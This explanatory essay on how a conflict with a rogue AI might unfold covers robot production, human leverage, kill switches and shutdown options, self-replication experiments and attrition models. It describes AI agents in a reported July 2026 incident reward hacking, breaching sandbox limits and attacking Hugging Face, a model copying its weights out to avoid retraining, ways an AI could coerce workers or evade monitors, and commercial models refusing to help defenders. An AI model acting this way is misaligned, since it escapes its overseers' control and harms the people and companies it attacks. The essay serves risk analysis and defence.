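Suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years they will have built

10,000 × (2^*n* − 1),

which reaches 100 million after about 13 years. If output doubles every six months, it takes about seven.

Production has already passed that starting point. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects other estimates, from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000. Starting from 50,000 a year, companies would reach 100 million in about 11 years if production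 doubled yearly, or six if it doubled every six months. Starting with five times as many robots shortens this by only a year or two, so the growth rate matters much more than the current number.

Few of these robots do industrial work. More than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*. Production is also concentrated in China, with estimates of its share ranging from 78% in Gasgoo's figures to about 97% in those reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwid*. A rogue AI that wanted millions of humanoids would need to use China's factories or build its own.

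The sum also counts every robot ever built, including broken ones. If 100 million robots each wore out a pair of hands every month, they would need 2.4 billion new hands a year. One leading maker sold a little over 10,000 hands last year. Other machines would do some of the work, since factories already use more than four million industrial robots, mostly arms fixed in place. But people usually repair these arms and bring them the parts they work on. Lee expects this arrangement to last, with machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

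The arithmetic fits Lee's estimate that going from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots would take 10 to 20 years. Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as that prototype.

### Could automated industry double every year?

Binder calculates how fast industry could expand if AI could already do all the thinking that people do at work, including controlling machines. He estimates that physical output could double about every year, even with no new technology.

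He uses *input-output tables*, which record what every industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses. He works out from these tables how much steel, electricity and machinery it would take to build more of everything, including robots.

A simplified example shows why growth could be so fast. Suppose an automated economy produces goods worth 100 a year. It uses up 50 as materials and energy and 5 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves a surplus of 45. If all its equipment is also worth 45, it can double its capacity in a year by reinvesting the whole surplus. If people consume half of the surplus, capacity grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months. These numbers are invented to match Binder's results. His actual calculation has to keep hundreds of industries in balance, since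 extra steel is useless without machine tools to shape it. He uses a method developed by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

Today's economy grows slowly by comparison because a new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured. So Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment.

The obvious objection is that bottlenecks would slow growth, and Binder answers several versions of it. Even allowing for construction time, the economy would double in well under two years. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy running on solar, batteries and nuclear power would still double in closer to two years than one. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result. That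 partly answers Lee's point about durability, because a robot that wears out ten times as fast costs roughly ten times as much to keep in service.

Growth would be much slower in the early years. Few autonomous factories exist now, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. A rogue AI that fought a war in those years could not count on explosive growth. The tables also cover companies' purchases but leave out what their workers know, so they cannot settle the argument over tacit knowledge.

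Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about a peaceful economy, but in a conflict, people could hold up everything else by refusing to do that one task.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

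People might not refuse to build what an AI needs. Cotra points out that an AI could manipulate or coerce them into building it, perhaps in secret, and that AI could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

An AI could often get people to do the work it needs by paying them. If it controlled ordinary companies, it could advertise jobs, pay good wages and send instructions through the usual software. A technician replacing a server would have no reason to ask who had really ordered it. If AI needs 30 million workers, that is less than 1% of the world's workforce, though those workers also depend on farmers, doctors and many others. If automation brings the number down to a few thousand, people willing to help it might fill most of the jobs.

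The cameras and earpieces in Lee's example would also weaken the workers' position. A specialist who knows how to run a chip factory can bargain, because the factory stops without them. If an AI supplies the knowledge, almost any healthy adult can do the job, and a striker is easy to replace.

Conquerors have often ruled populations whose work they needed. In May 1940 German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam, in a country of nearly nine million, and the Dutch commander surrendered the same day. Dutch officials then kept most of the administration running under German orders. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff for military trains and blocked food shipments to the west of the country. The strike continued until liberation, but around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. The Germans had other problems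 by then, including an Allied army in the south, so the strike alone did not decide the outcome, but it shows how severely a ruler who controls food can punish workers for refusing to work.

Human workers would still be a risk to an AI. They could work slowly, damage equipment, leak information or disable a site from inside. The AI would have to spend effort watching them, so it might prefer a robot even if the robot did the job less well.

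### How dependence affects the length of a conflict

An AI that cannot maintain its own power supply has a strong reason not to kill everyone. In an article for Scientific American, RAND's Michael Vermeer described four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, human help that stayed hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. AI is probably furthest from the last of these, so an AI that attacked in the near future would be more likely to try to disable or control people than to wipe them out.

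If such an attack only partly succeeded, a long contest could follow. The AI would need workers it couldn't replace, and people would need power stations and computers the AI had seized. Workers could shut the AI down by refusing to maintain the grid, but they might still give in first, because a city without power can run short of clean water within days. A copy of a model can sit on a disk for years without electricity, although someone has to switch it on again.

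If the attack succeeded completely, the fighting could be over in a week, and the AI might then rule a human workforce for decades. People would have some bargaining power, which they would gradually lose as robots took over their jobs.

The AI's need for robots gives it another reason to delay an attack, and gives people another reason to act early. If industry doubled every year, waiting two years would give the AI four times as many factories.

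The deterrent would not work on an AI that could achieve its goal before the power failed, or on one that did not care about continuing to run. An AI could also overestimate its robots, since it could not test them properly without removing the people who were quietly fixing their mistakes. It might then kill the workers it needed and stop running a few weeks later.

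## What people could do to stop a rogue AI

People own the buildings a rogue AI would run in, so they could cut the power, seize the servers or bomb them without waiting for the AI to run out of workers and spare parts. How well that worked would depend on how quickly they acted and how far the AI had spread by then. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, so people would have to shut down several sites even if the model had never tried to escape.

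### What leverage people have

The speeds and costs below are rough judgements, because nobody has used these measures against a hostile AI.

| Leverage | How fast it works | What it costs society | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access to data centres | Minutes to hours at a known site | The services that run there | The AI controls the doors and guards, or moves elsewhere |
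| Power supply | Minutes to days | Little for one site, many deaths for a whole region | Data centres generate their own power, or AI runs the grid |
| Chip production | Months to years | Scarce electronics and slower growth | The AI stockpiles chips or controls a factory |
| Armed force | Hours to days | Deaths, wrecked buildings and perhaps a war with another country | Armed forces come to depend on AI |
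| Legal authority | Hours with existing powers, years for new laws | Little if the order is narrow | The servers are abroad, or officials rely on AI to decide |
| Numbers | Days to weeks | Lost work and wages | Robots replace workers, or people take different sides |

The simplest way to stop a rogue AI is to physically switch off the servers it runs on. A technician can switch off each one in seconds, and its owner can switch it back on if the alarm was false. But somebody has to know which servers the AI is using, and it could be renting machines from hundreds of companies under false names.

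Cutting grid power might not stop a rogue AI for a day or more, because most large data centres have batteries and diesel generators that can run them that long. To stop it sooner, people would have to shut those down too. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Legislators wanted to prevent blackouts, but the equipment this requires could also help stop a rogue AI at a known site. If people didn't know the site and blacked out a whole region instead, they would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

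Stopping chip production would keep an AI from growing but would not stop it from running, because installed chips last for years. Armed force is much faster. A missile could destroy a data centre within hours, but it could also kill the people inside, and striking one in another country could start a war.

Legal orders can work quickly when only a few companies have to obey them. In January 2011, the Egyptian government told internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country went offline within hours. The OECD estimates that the five-day shutdown caused about $90 million in direct losses. No government has that authority over servers in other countries, and governments may be slow to gain new powers. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US experts rated 11 kinds of measures in early 2025. The experts were not optimistic about most of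 the measures, became more sceptical over three rounds of questions, and thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

There are also more than eight billion people. They can guard buildings, run equipment by hand and refuse to work for an AI. But organising them takes time, and hunger can force strikers back to work.

A gradual handover to AI could weaken several kinds of leverage at once. People might still control access to the data centres but depend on the machines too much to turn them off.

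### RAND's three last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world, people might have to consider much more drastic measures. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options" without asking whether they would work.

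The study assumes an AI that threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better whenever people can identify the targets.

To create a **high-altitude electromagnetic pulse**, the United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would produce a brief, intense electric field that creates high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. At the maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre wire would pick up 500 volts.

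Data centres might survive an electromagnetic pulse better than most other things. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, so a short wire that would pick up about 500 volts outside would pick up about 50 inside. Many modern electronics also have some protection against sudden voltages. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

The strongest part of the field also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the continental United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time so the atmosphere could recover between them.

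The damage to people would be enormous. A slower part of the pulse could wreck power lines and transformers, leaving cities without electricity even if the AI's chips survived. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Using the pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. That seems unlikely if the AI has protected robots and backup copies.

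**A global internet shutdown.** Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating the copies it already had. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The large companies that carry traffic between networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together.
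- The organisations that run the internet's central address book could switch it off. Nine of the 12 are in the United States and the others are in allied countries, so this is probably easier. However, other computers keep copies of the address book that would work for about a day, and an AI could simply use numerical addresses.
- People could disconnect the cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would get through.

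A shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services, factories and armies. It could even leave people unable to end the shutdown. In October 2021, a mistake disconnected Facebook's own network. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because engineers had lost the remote tools they would normally have used to fix it.

None of these methods removes the AI from machines it already occupies. People would have to find those machines without the internet, so a successful shutdown might turn a fast-moving crisis into a long search.

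**Specialised AI.** People could release programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Vermeer calls these *digital vermin*. They could also build a *hunter/killer AI* that finds the rogue's copies and deletes them.

Either a hunter AI or digital vermin would have to be very good at hacking, and the hunter would also have to stay under human control. The restrictions that keep the hunter under control could leave it too slow or too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent. A hidden off switch in the digital vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first. The damage to people could range from clogged computers to a second AI that nobody can stop.

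The hunter would have one advantage because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but it is also the most speculative.

He suggests combining them by using the hunter first, then shutting down the internet to stop survivors from spreading, and using the nuclear pulse only if everything else has failed. They would have to come in roughly that order because the hunter needs the internet to reach its targets, and the pulse could destroy the data centres the hunter runs on. He warns that even together they might not be enough.

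### Who is attacking?

Officials would have to realise they were fighting an AI before they could choose any of these measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people handled this problem in Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times in 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the government advising the president. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were researchers from RAND and elsewhere.

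The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

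What participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What it would mean for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as near Taiwan | An enemy to deter |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks everywhere as fast as possible | An essential partner |

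Officials would need to know whether China or a rogue AI was behind an attack, because the United States could hardly send warships towards Taiwan while asking China to help secure the world's networks. They might start a war with the country whose help they most needed if they wrongly blamed China, or share sensitive information with the attacker if they wrongly blamed an AI. A rogue AI could make itself harder to identify by imitating a government's hackers.

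Participants therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing rogue AI.

Participants doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous machines. Officials did not know which robots and vehicles were in use, which were most vulnerable or how to disconnect them safely. Private companies owned most of the equipment, and many robots might come from abroad. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an attacker could disable software ones. In two of the runs, participants also worried that building switches into so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

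They disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some feared that civilians would smash equipment people needed to recover.

Each run lasted only two hours, and RAND did not assess whether any response would have succeeded. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how such a conflict would end. It may also have been easier than a real conflict, because participants received a firm answer about the attacker a week into the scenario.

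### The break-in of July 2026

A real incident soon showed how confusing this could be. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online and broke into parts of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

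METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI to read most of the records, so some details may be wrong.

The agents were apparently trying to pass their tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

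OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the tests, but they advise that stopping them is not required |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and start to rebuild it |
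| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining versions of the main model |

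OpenAI raised the alarm that ended the tests about eight days after the break-in began, and more than seven weeks after the agents' messages were first seen. The leaders handling the July problems did not understand how important those messages were.

The two companies also didn't know at first that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, the companies discovered that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Both were cooperating and had good records, which might not be true of two hostile governments.

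Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI. Leading commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did work in hours that would normally take days. People who expect loyal AI to help them in a crisis would need to prepare and test it beforehand.

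The break-in makes it more believable that hundreds of AI agents can organise themselves without instructions, that some will risk failing their own task to help the group, and that the people in charge can mistake this for an ordinary fault. But agents also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

The incident is much weaker evidence of how a deliberate war would go. The agents were trying to get a good score by fooling an automated scorer. They weren't trying to take power, hurt anyone, or fool the people who might investigate later. They depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. An AI that expected a fight would presumably try to find other computers first.

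Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the danger is closer than this suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, so people might never get another warning as clear. This is her personal view, and it is mostly about how willing agents are to cooperate and deceive. An AI that took over a company's computers would still depend on people to keep them running.

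### Building an off switch

OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after the break-in. Automated monitors now read the written reasoning of more of its models and call staff at any hour when they find something serious. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a test and building tools that can stop every test of a certain kind at once. It eventually aims to have a shutdown system that needs no human decision in severe cases. Meanwhile, it put its largest planned training run on hold.

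OpenAI says its new monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responding within half an hour would then have been easily fast enough. It might be too slow against a faster AI, since a system that thinks 50 times as fast as people could do as much thinking in 30 minutes as a person does in about 25 hours.

An automatic switch also won't work if the monitor that triggers it misses the attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitors would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

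Salesforce, a business software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one agent or all the agents in a customer's account by blocking the credentials they need. This could help when a company's own agent misbehaves, but it would do much less against a copy that ran on a stolen server and no longer needed those credentials.

The law has a similar gap. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have helped stop copies that had escaped.

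People could stop some of those copies through the chips they run on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. An authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence, which would stop the chip even if nobody knew where it was. According to Axios, versions of this technology already exist, but the Center says they would need much better protection against tampering.

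Suppose each chip's licence lasts 30 days and expiry dates are spread evenly. If the authority stopped renewing licences, half the chips would stop working within 15 days and the rest within 30. One-day licences would stop a rogue AI much sooner, but a one-day fault in the licensing system could then stop chips used by hospitals and the AI's opponents.

Older chips would keep working without a licence. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and all new ones needed licences, the old chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But most would still exist, and a rogue AI could run on them. Countries that make advanced chips would also have to agree to include the controls, or the AI could look for chips from countries that hadn't.

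The licensing authority would be an obvious target. An AI, a government or a small group of people planning a coup could capture it, license their own chips and switch off everyone else's. Requiring several countries to approve a mass shutdown would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the shutdown down.

An off switch can affect an AI's choices even if nobody uses it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* treats kill switches as leverage against a rogue AI. However, the threat of being shut off could also give an AI more reason to attack before the switch was ready, unless it believed that people would leave it running if it behaved.

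### When to use it

The best time to stop a rogue AI is when it has reached only a few machines, but that is also when there is least evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose pausing a group of agents costs $1 million, and letting them continue would cause $1 billion of damage if they were rogue. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that they are rogue is above 0.1%. If the chance is 1%, staff should pause every time, even though about 99 out of 100 pauses will be false alarms. After a dozen false alarms, their manager may tell them to pause less readily.

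When an early shutdown succeeds, it also becomes hard to show that it was needed. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its office computers. About an hour later it shut down the whole pipeline, although it had no evidence that the attack had reached the pipeline's controls. Fuel stopped flowing for five days, and many filling stations ran out. Nobody can know what would have happened if the company had waited.

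Waiting quickly becomes expensive if an AI is spreading. Suppose it starts at one site and the number of sites doubles every day. Shutting down a site costs $1 million, and each attempt has a 99% chance of catching the copy there.

| Day | Sites | Cost of shutting them all down | Chance of catching every copy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | $1 million | 99% |
| 5 | 32 | $32 million | 72% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about $1 billion | 0.003% |
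| 15 | 32,768 | about $33 billion | practically zero |

By day 10, even a very good shutdown would miss about ten sites. If the AI kept doubling, it would regain its previous size in less than a week. These figures are invented, and a real AI might spread more slowly or run out of sites. But the figures show how a delay of a few days could turn an incident that one company can contain into a long contest.

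The July break-in followed the same pattern on a small scale. Stopping on 27 June would have required OpenAI only to interrupt a test. By the end of July, OpenAI had begun rebuilding a group of compromised computers, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and publicly disclosed its part in an attack on another company.

A government would find the decision harder. It might have to shut down someone else's data centres, possibly in another country, on the advice of experts who disagreed with each other. If it waited until people had died, as in RAND's exercise, few would question the decision, but by then the AI might be in so many places that only something like a global internet shutdown could slow it down.

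Officials could make early action easier by agreeing on rules beforehand. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this by making a pause the default, so staff no longer have to prove the danger is real. Governments could set similar rules for large data centres, practise using them, and compensate companies for false alarms. The rules would also need to cover ambiguous cases, because an AI that knew the threshold for a shutdown would try to make its activity look like an ordinary fault until it had spread too far to stop.

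## How scattered rogue AIs could survive or be worn down

If people failed to stop a rogue AI while it was on its first few machines, the most likely kind of long conflict would be a hunt for its copies. Thousands of them would run on stolen or rented computers in many countries, too weak to overthrow a government but too spread out to remove all at once. The length of the hunt would depend mainly on whether people removed copies faster than the remaining ones made more.

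### What the copies would need

AI researchers call this kind of spread *rogue replication*. METR's 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, found no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying to a large scale. Agents would need money, but they could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of the takings from one common fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier by email. They could rent chips through shell companies or buy gaming hardware. If they were competent at staying anonymous, they could probably hide most of their sites from the authorities.

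That income would pay for a lot of computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a chip that can run a capable small model at $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, ten thousand chips would cost about $90 million to $175 million a year.

The copies would also need people to open bank accounts, sign leases and replace broken machines, though these helpers might not know whom they were working for. Christina Chapman kept laptops in her Arizona home so that North Korean workers could pose as US residents, and helped them get jobs at more than 300 companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million in about three years, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Hired helpers like her can hide a distant employer for a long time, but investigators who find them also find the machines they keep.

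Scattered copies could communicate through ordinary websites. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on a nearly dormant German programmers' wiki. The agents were meant to have read-only access to the internet, but the wiki accepted changes through the kind of web request they could make. Researchers have since found at least ten other sites that OpenAI agents used this way. Blocking every page that accepts text would be hopeless, but investigators can also read messages left on public pages.

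### What AI has managed to copy so far

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to replicate. They cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping access to it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at the early steps and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running, the skill rogue AIs would most need in a long conflict. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

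RepliBench scored each skill separately. In 2026 several teams tested the steps together.

Air and colleagues told AI agents to break into a server and install a working model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for a version released nine months earlier. It installed Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, rather than itself, because customers who rent Claude have no access to its weights. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time, before the researchers ended the test.

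The targets were easy because each had one deliberate flaw, no defences and a stored password that gave full access to the machine, and the agents knew where to look. The researchers expect the main obstacle on the real internet to be finding vulnerable servers that have suitable chips.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It used a small open-weight model to find its own targets and plan each break-in. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. After seven days it had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, so it doubled a little more often than every two days. Infected machines with powerful chips ran the model for the weaker ones. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public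 after the model's training ended.

In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across even cheaper devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the open model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines in a simulated network of Android devices in four of five trials. But the devices had an open connection that required no password, and the model giving the orders ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The forecast also assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate.

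Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right that the Android test left out the hardest parts, but his objection does not apply to Guan's worm, which broke into machines and ran its own model on them.

None of the three teams tested whether copies could survive a determined search, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. All three also told the AI to spread, so their results don't show whether it would choose to do so on its own. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts to spread in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained an older Claude model on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials.

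### Amodei's warning and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" in 6 to 12 months. He was describing a stronger version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Franzen reports that Amodei had in mind a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and thought it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

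Amodei's warning depends on AI continuing to improve at an accelerating rate. He described what a swarm could do, without claiming that it probably would. He gave the warning while arguing that AI companies should slow down together, and he expected the possible damage to keep growing if models became more powerful without better safeguards. His window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

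Security experts objected mostly to the claim that AI agents could hack the "entire internet." Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that this would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched." Sabin also notes that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on the agents behind the July attack.

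Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the most useful objection, which is that an AI swarm needs a model and chips, while an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company can cut it off, and if it uses an open one, somebody has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." Guan's worm partly escapes this limit by stealing the computing it needs. But the owner of an expensive chip is likely to notice if it is busy all night, so the worm may not be able to use stolen chips for long.

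Others thought the threat was serious even without a total takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. That claim matters more for the length of a conflict, because a swarm can be hard to remove without taking over the whole internet.

### A race between copying and removal

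Suppose 10,000 copies are running, and they would double every month if left alone. Let *r* be the rate at which they multiply and *k* the rate at which people remove them. After *t* months the number of copies is

10,000 × *e*^((*r* − *k*)*t*).

If the copies double every month, *r* is about 0.69. If people remove 40% of the copies each month, *k* is about 0.51, and at 60% it is about 0.92.

| Share removed each month | Copies after 6 months | Copies after 12 months | Time until one copy is left |
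|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 640,000 | 41 million | Never |
| 40% | 30,000 | 89,000 | Never |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| 60% | 2,600 | 690 | 41 months |
| 80% | 41 | None | 10 months |

The copies still double about every 3.8 months at 40%, but at 60% they halve about every 3.1 months. Even then, people need well over three years to get down to the last copy. Most of the danger would pass much earlier, since fewer than one in ten of the original number would remain after a year.

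Faster copying would make rogue AIs far harder to wear down. Zhou and Freeman expect small copies to double in a matter of days. If they doubled every three days, people would have to remove more than a fifth of them every day just to stop the growth. Air and colleagues cite a figure that half of all companies that discover an intruder take more than ten days to do so. In ten days, the copies would multiply tenfold. Shutting down the internet would slow the copying but make the remaining copies harder to find.

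An average removal rate can also be misleading. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 copies are well hidden, people remove 40% of those and 60% of the rest each month, and each new copy hides as well as the one that made it. The total falls to about 5,300 in six months, which looks like success. After a year it is back to about 9,500, and more than nine-tenths of the copies are well hidden.

No population of copies could double for ever, because it would run out of machines. Let *M* be the largest number of copies that the available chips can support, and suppose growth slows in proportion to how much of that room the copies have filled. If *k* is smaller than *r*, their number settles at

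*M*(1 − *k*/*r*).

If there is room for 100,000 copies and people remove 40% of them each month, the population settles at about 26,000. Taking away half the chips the copies can reach would cut this to about 13,000. Raising the removal rate to 45% would do almost as much, and any rate above 50% would eventually eliminate the copies. So when the removal rate is just under 50%, a few more investigators might reduce the population as much as securing half the vulnerable machines, but when it is far below 50%, denying the AI chips would work better.

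All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured *k* for a hostile AI, and it would probably change as both sides learned.

### Why small copies might outlast large ones

A frontier model, one of the most capable, has fewer places to hide because it may need many expensive chips connected by fast cables, and few buildings have them. Someone would also have to steal its weights first. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade Research tests by Air and colleagues filled about 119 gigabytes and needed two data-centre chips. The smaller one ran on a single chip and could fit on a good gaming computer.

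Smaller machines are more numerous but much less useful. The Dispute Index reports that Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At that speed, an agent would take a month to produce a million tokens of reasoning, which it can easily use on a long task. Copies like these might survive for years in forgotten devices without being able to plan much.

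Guan's worm used both machines with powerful chips and weaker ones, which suggests removing the powerful ones first. The weaker machines would then have no way to run the AI model until the worm found another powerful one.

A large rogue model that could not save itself might leave smaller ones behind. It could train a smaller model to imitate it or, like Claude in the tests, install someone else's open-weight model and give it instructions. The smaller model might not share its goals. A hunted copy would run the same risk if it replaced itself with a newer, better model, so some copies might stay weak instead.

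### What long civil wars suggest

Rebels can also be too weak to win and too scattered to eliminate. In a 2004 article, *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?*, Fearon found that civil wars fought since 1945 were usually short if they grew out of coups or popular revolutions. Some of the wars he studied had not ended, so he had to estimate median lengths. His estimate was about 28 years for the 17 wars in which rebels relied heavily on contraband such as opium, coca or diamonds, and 6 years for the others.

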